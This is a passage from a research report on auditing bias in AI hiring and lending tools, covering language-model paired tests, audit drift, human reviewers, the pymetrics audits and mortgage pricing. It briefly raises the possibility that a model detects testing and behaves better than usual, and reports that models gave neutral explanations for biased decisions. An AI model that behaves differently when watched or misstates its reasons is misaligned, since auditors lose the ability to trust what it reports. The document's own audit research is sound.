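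In lending, the bias ran the other way. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, varying the credit score among three values and labelling the applicant either Black or white. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. For applicants with a low credit score of 654, the gaps grew to 13.3 points and 0.47 points. On an average loan, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years. All eight models tested suggested higher rates for Black applicants.

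One of those models, Claude 3 Opus, gave a usable answer for only 74% of the applications labelled Black, compared with nearly all of those labelled white. Refusing to answer more often for one group is also unequal treatment, and an auditor who looked only at completed answers would miss it.

US lenders are not allowed to use race in these decisions, so the race label made the test artificial. When Bowen and colleagues replaced it with distinctive names, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points. They do not expect banks to use a general-purpose chatbot for underwriting, but note that customer-service tools routinely receive names and addresses.

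They also had a record of borrowers' repayments, which most paired tests lack. Among 1,000 approved loans from 2022, Black and white borrowers fell behind on repayments at similar rates. When the prompt gave the borrowers' actual race, the model still suggested higher interest rates for Black borrowers after accounting for credit risk. A lender that followed these suggestions would have no evident financial reason for the difference.

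### What newer models do

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, no model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

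Gao and colleagues suspect that developers changed post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after its initial training on text. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was their only model from 2023. A later version of it was already rating minority teachers higher in the Texas experiment, so either the change came early or the results depend on the kind of job.

A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points in favour of Black names, but a candidate who loses an interview because of her name is still harmed even if another candidate benefits. Some of the differences may be noise, since Keita and colleagues note that identical requests can return different outputs.

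Realistic details can bring out a bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias with short prompts that told models not to discriminate. When they added a company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Asked to explain their reasoning, the models gave neutral grounds for the biased decisions.

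Karvonen and Marks reduced these gaps by changing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text. They compared the average activations for text about Black and white people to find a "direction" associated with race, and did the same for sex. They then moved each applicant's position along both directions to the midpoint. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. An employer can do this only with access to the model's internals, which customers renting a commercial model normally lack.

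Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés and had five mostly older models estimate salaries for them, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

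### Why the results point in different directions

| Task | Who got the better result |
|---|---|
| Rating teaching applicants | Women and, in general, minority candidates |
| Recommending mortgages | White applicants |
| Choosing interviewees, with realistic company details | Black and female candidates |
| Choosing candidates for a phone interview | White and male candidates in the one model from 2023; Black and female candidates, or neither group, in later ones |
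| Estimating salaries | Men; results by race were less consistent |

Which group a model favours seems to depend heavily on the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested higher mortgage rates for Black borrowers, but a version of the same model gave Black teachers higher ratings. The type of decision may also matter. GPT-4o mini slightly favoured Black names when choosing interviewees and gave men higher salary estimates. A vendor therefore cannot use a test that finds no bias in interview selection as evidence that a model's salary estimates are unbiased.

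The pay-off of changing how race is signaled showed in the mortgage experiment, where the size of the gap changed when names replaced labels. The effects of instructions against bias are less predictable. In the mortgage experiment, telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. A reminder to obey fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. The EEOC instruction made little difference in the Texas experiment, and Karvonen and Marks's anti-bias prompts failed once the two added realistic details.

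Some hiring products use a language model only to measure how closely a résumé matches a job description, and then rank candidates by that match. *BiasLab* (2026) cites the best-known test of such models, a 2024 experiment by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in which the models favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases and never favoured Black male names over white male ones. The training that may have reversed the bias in chatbots did not necessarily affect these models, which score matches rather than answer "yes" or "no".

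No experiment varied all these choices at once, so their separate effects remain uncertain. Auditors should therefore test the product with the employer's own instructions, job descriptions and type of decision.

### When the model changes after the audit

Even a test that matches the employer's set-up shows only how the model behaved on the day of the test. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. The audit sent 248,400 requests to models from five providers.

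Each model acted as a venture capital investor. It read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini varied the founder's sex, origin and university. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. There were 216 profiles, and each model saw every profile 25 times for each pitch.

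The table gives the advantage of an elite university as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the amounts. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Model | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, same name throughout | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0, then 3.7, then 3.8 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
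| DeepSeek V3.1, then V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large, 2024 version, then 2025 version | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six different pitches. Founders from elite universities did better in every run, and the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

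The size of the preference was much less stable. For GPT-4.1, the elite advantage fell from about €17,000 to €13,000 in a year, although the model's name and the prompt stayed the same. An advantage for French names disappeared. Taken together, the changes across nine effects were statistically significant, but none was significant on its own under Facchini's strictest test. Claude Fable 5.1 also changed significantly within five weeks under the same name.

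In DeepSeek's newer model, the preference for elite founders shifted from the amount awarded towards the choice of whom to fund. The gap in funding rates between elite and other founders grew from 7 percentage points in the older model to 33 in the newer one. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who measured only these amounts would have reported an improvement.

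Facchini distinguishes two ways a model can drift from what was audited. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or altering the default settings. In product drift, the provider retires the model or puts a different one behind the same name. Google did this in October 2026, when it began to answer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed the switch in a changelog but not in the model's responses. With GPT-4.1, Facchini could not tell from the outputs which kind of drift had occurred.

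A year after the 2025 audit of four models, the providers had retired two, and a hosting platform had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. OpenAI has scheduled the fourth, GPT-4.1, for shutdown in January 2027. The providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. Yet New York City's bias-audit law lets an employer rely on an audit result for up to a year.

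Facchini therefore proposes that organisations repeat an audit when the model changes, not on a fixed date. A retirement notice or a redirect would trigger a new test. Providers would have to announce changes and state in every response which version produced it, and organisations would keep that record along with the exact wording of their tests. Facchini also suggests testing a provider's successive models as a class, because the direction of a preference may persist from one model to the next. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids much of the problem, because it decides when the model changes.

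The experiment did not test hiring or consumer credit, and it does not show that race or sex gaps in CV screening drift by similar amounts. A preference for elite universities is not unlawful in itself and may have an economic justification. Facchini also formed the theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds. But employers rent models from the same providers on the same terms, so they face the same risk. A modest change matters most to an employer whose audited impact ratio was close to 0.8.

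### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Employers often respond to worries about biased software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what that review achieves. They recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and analysed 1,526 screening decisions for 16 occupations. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. All the candidates appeared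 to be men. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control their bias. They excluded decisions in which the participant picked the unqualified candidate, so every remaining selection had two candidates from one group and one from the other.

The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, were:

| Simulated AI | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
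|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended no white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who said the recommendations were poor changed their choices. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, although no individual comparison was statistically significant.

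The experiment may make reviewers look more passive than they are. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the software did not lead participants to choose a worse candidate. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment did not test whether participants would notice that more serious mistake. Participants were also not filling real jobs. Still, a biased recommendation can influence choices between similar candidates without being noticed, and recruiters may have even less time than the participants did. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments found conflicting evidence on whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias.

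### Green's argument about human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can supervise algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. Green argued that these policies can do harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable, because an agency can say that a human is in charge. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved the decision.

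The hurried caseworkers in the invented benefits agency could easily take the blame in this way. Green would require the agency to show, before adopting the tool, that it is appropriate and that its form of oversight works, and then to submit that case to public review. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings and written by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment, similarly argues that current rules requiring a human in the loop fall short.

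One argument for keeping human reviewers is that they can be useful even when they fail to correct bias. Wilson and colleagues cite Reuben Binns's work on the case for human involvement: a person can adapt to circumstances, be accountable for a decision, and give reasons that an applicant can challenge. A caseworker who phones a family about a missing letter may prevent a wrongful benefit cut even if she would never notice a racial disparity. Another argument is that weak review should be improved by giving reviewers more time and the power to overrule the software, since removing them would leave the biased recommendation in place.

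Green's proposal is compatible with both replies, since it requires evidence that oversight works but does not forbid oversight. The résumé experiment supports the claim that people often fail to correct bias. No screening experiment can test whether oversight rules make officials more willing to adopt bad tools, because that is a question about institutions.

### What paired tests miss

A name is an imperfect signal of race, because it can also suggest education, income or citizenship. Keita and colleagues added affiliations and languages to their résumés to strengthen the signal. Four models then identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost perfectly. They identified only 8% of the white versions as white, and mostly answered that they could not tell.

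Tests that only compare names with each other can also miss a penalty that all the names share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a test that included résumés with no name. For one underqualified résumé, a Gemini model gave lower scores to the versions with Black, Hispanic and white names than to the nameless version.

A test can detect only the influence of the details it changes. If a product deletes names before the model reads a résumé, it will pass a test that changes only names, even if the model responds to other signs of race or sex. Gaebler and colleagues found that software could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from redacted applications, and that removing names and pronouns barely changed the impact ratios. Karvonen and Marks saw bias when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college.

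Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, changes several such clues at once to find the individual decisions that depended on them. In a test on US census data, correcting those decisions raised the impact ratio, but not to 0.8, because education and other apparently legitimate factors were also correlated with protected traits. The method misses clues that the auditor does not list.

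A tool can also treat applicants equally and still score them badly. A program that rated CVs by their number of commas would pass every paired test but be useless for hiring. To show that a tool works, an employer needs evidence about what happens to the people it selects. *Better Together* (2025) found that finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. However, this result measures interviewers' opinions, not performance in the job. Experiments with invented applicants also can't show what happens to real ones. For that, researchers need a vendor's records, such as those that Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

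Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Bare prompts and names made famous by earlier experiments could reveal the test. Karvonen and Marks found bias only in realistic settings, which fits this explanation, but the added details may simply have changed how the models judged candidates. An auditor can reduce the risk by mixing her test pairs with ordinary applications and sending them through the employer's normal system.

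## Records of hiring systems in use

Some hiring tools do not use applicants' names, so a tester cannot check them for bias by changing the name on an application. The vendor pymetrics, for example, had applicants play online games and scored them on how they played. To find out whether its models favoured any group, researchers had to get access inside the company or examine what happened to real applicants.

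Academics paid by pymetrics and the company's own researchers both found that its hiring system met the four-fifths rule. An independent team with records of 4.2 million applications found that about one in ten positions failed the rule for Black applicants. These findings are compatible because the three teams tested different things.

### From a game to a recommendation

The games measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Each applicant played 12 or 16 of them. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how pymetrics turned the results into a model for a particular job. (This is Christo Wilson, not the Kyra Wilson who ran the résumé experiments.)

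1. The employer chose at least 50 successful employees in the role, who played the games.
2. pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players.
3. A program learned which patterns of play distinguished the employees from the comparison group.
4. A data scientist tried the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex. If the model failed the four-fifths rule, pymetrics looked for a fairer version. If it could not find one, its policy was not to launch the model.

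The finished model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of the applicants for a position. Some employers saw finer grades, such as "highly recommended". Employers made the final decision, but a position received 2,404 applications on average, so recruiters were unlikely to consider people the software had not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count applicants who were not recommended as rejected.

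The pymetrics models did not use race or sex, but the way people played the company's games could act as a proxy for either. In the data that Wilson and colleagues examined, men and women differed significantly on 19 of the 64 features extracted from the games, and racial groups also differed on some.

### The audit that pymetrics paid for

Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. They took several steps to protect their independence. The company paid the university in full, through a grant, before it saw the findings. The auditors published their contract and budget, and they could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix the problems. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

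The auditors read the source code and the working files from seven completed projects, including the full data for one. They confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not train models on race or sex. They then acted as a dishonest client and supplied training data designed to produce a biased model. Each time, the software either flagged the model as biased or found a fair one.

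Human error was harder to rule out because pymetrics' software did not stop a data scientist from uploading a model without testing it for bias. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The auditors also looked into missing results. Some racial groups had more gaps in their data than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median of all players, which might misrepresent a group that tends to play differently. When the auditors filled the gaps in several other ways, the model they were testing still passed.

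Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed their audit, within an agreed scope. Under that agreement, they did not question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. They also did not test whether the company's games measure anything relevant to a job, or check its yearly tests of its models on real applicants. At the company's request, they removed the section on model training from their original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, which refers readers to a less detailed account in their paper.

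The audit is good evidence that pymetrics tested its models before launch in the way it claimed, but it does not show how real applicants fared afterwards.

### How an average hides a disparity

Pymetrics' own researchers studied 60 models that the company had built for 26 employers and used to score about 400,000 real applicants. The average impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white ones was 0.93, above the 0.8 threshold.

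Although the ratios averaged 0.93, some models may have failed by falling below 0.8. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratios varied, was 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have failed.

Pooling all the applicants, as if they had applied for one job, can hide even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the authors of the independent study, imagines a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

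| Job | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.33 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, although the pooled figures show perfect equality. The impact ratio is 0.75 for White applicants to the warehouse job and 0.60 for Black applicants to the finance job. A higher selection rate for Black applicants to the warehouse job does not help Black applicants who want to work in finance.

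Pooling results across jobs can also hide a disparity in one job when no other job has an opposite disparity. Suppose ten jobs attract equal numbers of applicants and white applicants pass at 60% in all of them. Black applicants pass at 57% in nine jobs and 36% in the tenth. The pooled ratio is 0.92, although the ratio for the tenth job is 0.60.

Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose a tool passes 80% of each group for warehouse work and 30% of each group for finance. If three quarters of Black applicants apply for finance and the rest for warehouse work, and the proportions are reversed for white applicants, the pooled pass rates are 42.5% for Black applicants and 67.5% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.63.

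### One position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues read the 1978 federal guidelines as requiring a separate calculation for each job. They obtained pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each racial group, they tested the positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

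The finance job in the example would meet both conditions. The gap between the pass rates is 0.20. Across both groups the pass rate is 0.40, so the standard error, the typical size of a chance gap, is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.069

The gap is 2.9 times the standard error, and anything above 1.96 counts as significant.

In hundreds of such tests, however, some results will look significant by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and sets stricter limits for those near the top. In a set of 100 tests, for example, the limit for the tenth result is a probability of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. The correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5% or less, or at most about four of the 82 flagged for Black applicants.

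| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

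Every group passes the adverse impact test when the positions are pooled. White applicants rarely faced adverse impact, so pooling hid disparities mostly by diluting them, not by cancelling them out. The corrected figures better show how common adverse impact was across the vendor's clients, but the uncorrected ones may also matter in law because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

The affected positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended both groups for each of these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced. The Asian figure is higher because many more Asian people applied.

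Grouping similar jobs together also hid much of the adverse impact. For computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but eight of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also examined the combinations of race and sex that the paid audit had left out. Among applications from Black women, 44% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35%.

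These models had passed a bias test before launch. One likely reason they still produced these results is that applicants for a particular job may play the games differently from the bias group, which pymetrics drew from past players in many jobs and countries. Wilson and colleagues raised this concern in 2020. pymetrics told them that it tested its models on real applicants every year and replaced any that failed, but neither study examined how well this worked. pymetrics may have later replaced the models for some of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues flagged.

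The earlier results might reasonably have reassured an employer about its own vacancies. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the independent study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that buyers tend to take an audit's findings at face value. A typical position had thousands of applicants, so many employers could have checked their own impact ratios if enough applicants had stated their race.

Researchers at pymetrics argue that critics should compare its game-based models with the standardised tests that large employers would otherwise use, many of which, they say, produce larger racial gaps. If that is true for a particular job, replacing the games with an older test could widen the gap. But that would not justify a model with a large disparity if pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory one. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether the company could have done so, so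 their findings do not establish that any employer broke the law.

### Rejected by every employer

A vendor's records can also link one person's applications to different employers, so researchers can use them to test Creel and Hellman's worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. The independent study, which Creel co-wrote, calls this outcome systemic rejection.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10%, or about 3,600 people, received no recommendation from pymetrics. Among those who applied to exactly ten, 4% received none, which is only about 21 of 522 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

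Some people would fail everywhere even if every decision were independent. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues calculated a baseline. Take someone who applies to positions X, Y and Z. If the three decisions were unrelated, her chance of failing at all of them would be the three rejection rates multiplied together. For a rough idea of the result, suppose that every position rejects 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data:

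- Rejected by all of four positions: 0.418⁴ ≈ 3%
- Rejected by all of ten positions: 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%

The study calculated its baseline from each position's own rejection rate instead of the average rate. Systemic rejection was significantly more common than this baseline for every number of applications.

Employers shared 42 of the models, so a person who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score twice. More often, the models differed but relied on the same evidence, because pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly one evening could therefore be at a disadvantage for most of a year.

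Bommasani and colleagues also applied their baseline to Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, which sent invented applications to large US companies. The baseline predicted the rate of systemic rejection well in that experiment, so they infer that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of centralised screening.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so they had few weak candidates for every employer to reject. Real applicants differ more. If some are poorly suited to most of the jobs they apply for, separate human recruiters would also reject them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Their result shows that the decisions were linked, but not how much of the link came from using one vendor.

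### Could an applicant escape by applying more widely?

The researchers could investigate this because pymetrics's models always produce the same output from the same data. They chose 1,000 applicants at random, asked the company to run the applicants' data through 495 models, and obtained usable results for 939 applicants.

Each of them would have received a recommendation from at least one model. The least successful person received recommendations from 52 models, about 11% of the total. If she had picked ten models at random, she would still have had about a one-in-three chance of being rejected by all ten.

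Nobody applies for every kind of job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They limited each person to models that had scored some of the same applicants as the models she had faced. This raised the average number of models available to each person from 1.23 to 145, from which they drew a fixed number at random. The share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, whereas it would have done so at ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only brought the application to a recruiter's attention.

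These results suggest that few people were rated unsuitable by every model. But applicants do not know which employers share a vendor, or which models would score the way they play highly.

### What the pymetrics records leave out

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. They expect their totals to be too low, since untested positions may also have had disparities. The percentages could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from those who do not.

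The applicants came from around the world. 16% said they lived in the United States, although more than half gave no country. London was the most common city. The four-fifths rule is a useful benchmark for all the applicants, but it is legally relevant only for jobs that US law covers.

The records end in 2022, and *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports that Harver now owns pymetrics. The findings do not show how its current models perform, and they may not apply to software that reads CVs, including the language models that employers have adopted since 2022.

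Neither the paid audit nor the independent study tested whether people who scored well on the games did well on the job. The records also end with the recommendation, so they do not show whom employers hired.

Other vendors may not allow a similar study. pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from drafts but not veto the results. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data or asking applicants about race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

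### Barcelona Activa's shortlists

Researchers can also ask the organisation that uses a system for its records. Galdón-Clavell did this at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, and analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy. The audit divided the process into seven stages, from the employer's vacancy, through the analyst's search and shortlist, to the employer's final choice.

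The near parity between women and men in overall hiring is uncertain, because the agency does not systematically collect information on what employers decide after they receive a shortlist. The shortlists themselves are better documented, and they show a gap that depends on pay:

| Minimum to maximum salary | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
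| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |

An audit of only the low-paid jobs would have found nothing wrong. The middle band falls just below the four-fifths benchmark, which has no legal force in Spain but can help auditors decide where to look.

The shortlists also reinforced existing gender divisions between occupations. In property and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were already a large majority, their share rose on the shortlists. The process also matched women's profiles to lower-paid vacancies than men's in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

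The data do not include qualifications or experience, so differences in either may explain some of these gaps. The gaps are also harder to explain because the matching logic of the vendor's platform, TalentClue, is secret. The same person can appear in many entries, but standard significance tests assume that entries are independent, so they may make the results look more certain than they are.

The audit's results are least certain for small groups. The data include only 285 entries for people recorded as non-binary or "other". About 10 of these were shortlisted, compared with the 34 expected at the men's rate. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is unclear. People aged 55 and over do not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

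The main data also lack gender for 24% of records and country of origin for 14.5%, according to Galdón-Clavell. The gender figure is hard to reconcile with the audit's count of more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would leave at most about 17,000 of the 497,000 with no gender recorded.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates fell from 18% to 9% over the same period, which left less room for a large gap. The records are not enough to determine whether the process became fairer or only more competitive.

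Galdón-Clavell argues that agencies should therefore monitor outcomes continuously, with help from independent evaluators. She founded Eticas, the auditing firm whose method she used, so she has a commercial interest in that recommendation. Her other proposals would cost the agency less. Analysts could record their search terms and their reasons for leaving candidates out. The agency could also buy a platform only if the vendor agreed to share its documentation, its own test results and the data needed for an independent audit.

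## Records and investigations of automated lending

Lenders know which borrowers repaid, whereas pymetrics and Barcelona Activa had no information on how well the people they selected did. Researchers can use repayment records to check whether differences in approval or price match differences in risk. Outside mortgage lending, however, US lenders seldom know an applicant's race, so they struggle to measure racial disparities.

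### How a risk estimate becomes a price

The bank in the car-loan example only approved or refused. Many lenders also use the estimated risk to set the interest rate. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, spends 6% of each loan on funding and running costs, and recovers half the money when a borrower defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, the lender breaks even at the interest rate *r* that satisfies:

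(1 − *p*) × (1 + *r*) + *p* × 0.5 = 1.06

An applicant with a 6% chance of default is charged 9.6% interest, one with a 12% chance 13.6%, and one with an 18% chance 18.3%. If state law capped interest at 18%, the lender would refuse the third applicant. A model that overstates someone's risk can therefore lead the lender to refuse her or charge her a higher interest rate. An auditor who counts only approvals would miss the higher rate.

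### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because the government collects those details to monitor the market. A company that offers car loans, credit cards or personal loans has to estimate applicants' race and sex before it can test its own model for discrimination.

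The usual method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Take an applicant whose surname and area have these invented figures:

| Group | Share of people with her surname | Residents of her area per million of the group nationally | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Black | 0.30 | 12 | 3.6 | 69% |
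| Other | 0.10 | 4 | 0.4 | 8% |

Each probability is the group's product divided by the total, 5.2. Her surname alone suggests she is white, but her address makes it more likely that she is Black.

Mistakes in these estimates can change the result of an audit. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The lender labels each applicant with their most likely race, but a quarter of those it labels Black are white, and a tenth of those it labels white are Black. If the mistakes are unrelated to creditworthiness, the lender will measure approval rates of 65% for Black applicants and 78% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.83, and pass a four-fifths test that it should fail.

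The method can also make the measured gap too wide, because it is most likely to mistake Black people for white if they live in mostly white areas. If those areas are richer and their residents have better credit records, the applicants whom the lender correctly labels Black will have worse records than Black applicants in general.

### What mortgage records show

Mortgage records avoid this problem, and one part of the market also comes close to a natural experiment. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two federally sponsored companies, guarantee many US mortgages against default. Their fee depends on the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A lender that has paid the fee bears little of the default risk, so this risk cannot easily justify charging different rates to two borrowers with the same score and ratio.

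In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues used this feature to compare borrowers of equivalent risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. In the paper's 2019 version, the estimated gap on home-purchase loans was 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points), or about $240 in the first year of a $300,000 mortgage.

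By the time of the study, 45% of the largest US mortgage lenders offered online or app-based applications, according to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*. For loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the published study found similar rate gaps at online "FinTech" lenders and at others, although some people had hoped that replacing loan officers with software would narrow such gaps. For loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the FinTech gaps were smaller in some periods. A pricing program can produce such a gap without data on race. For example, it could charge more to people who are unlikely to compare offers, and those people may more often be Black or Latino.

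The 2019 version estimated that from 2009 to 2015 lenders rejected between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications because of discrimination, but it found no discrimination in approvals by FinTech lenders.

Later research disputes parts of this account. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo's *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021) examined both interest rates and "discount points", upfront payments that buy a lower rate, on FHA loans. Minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and the two differences cancelled out. The borrowers may have had less cash to pay upfront, which would make the rate gap a poor measure of how lenders treated them. This result does not directly address the finding on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but it shows why a study of loan prices should include upfront payments as well as rates.

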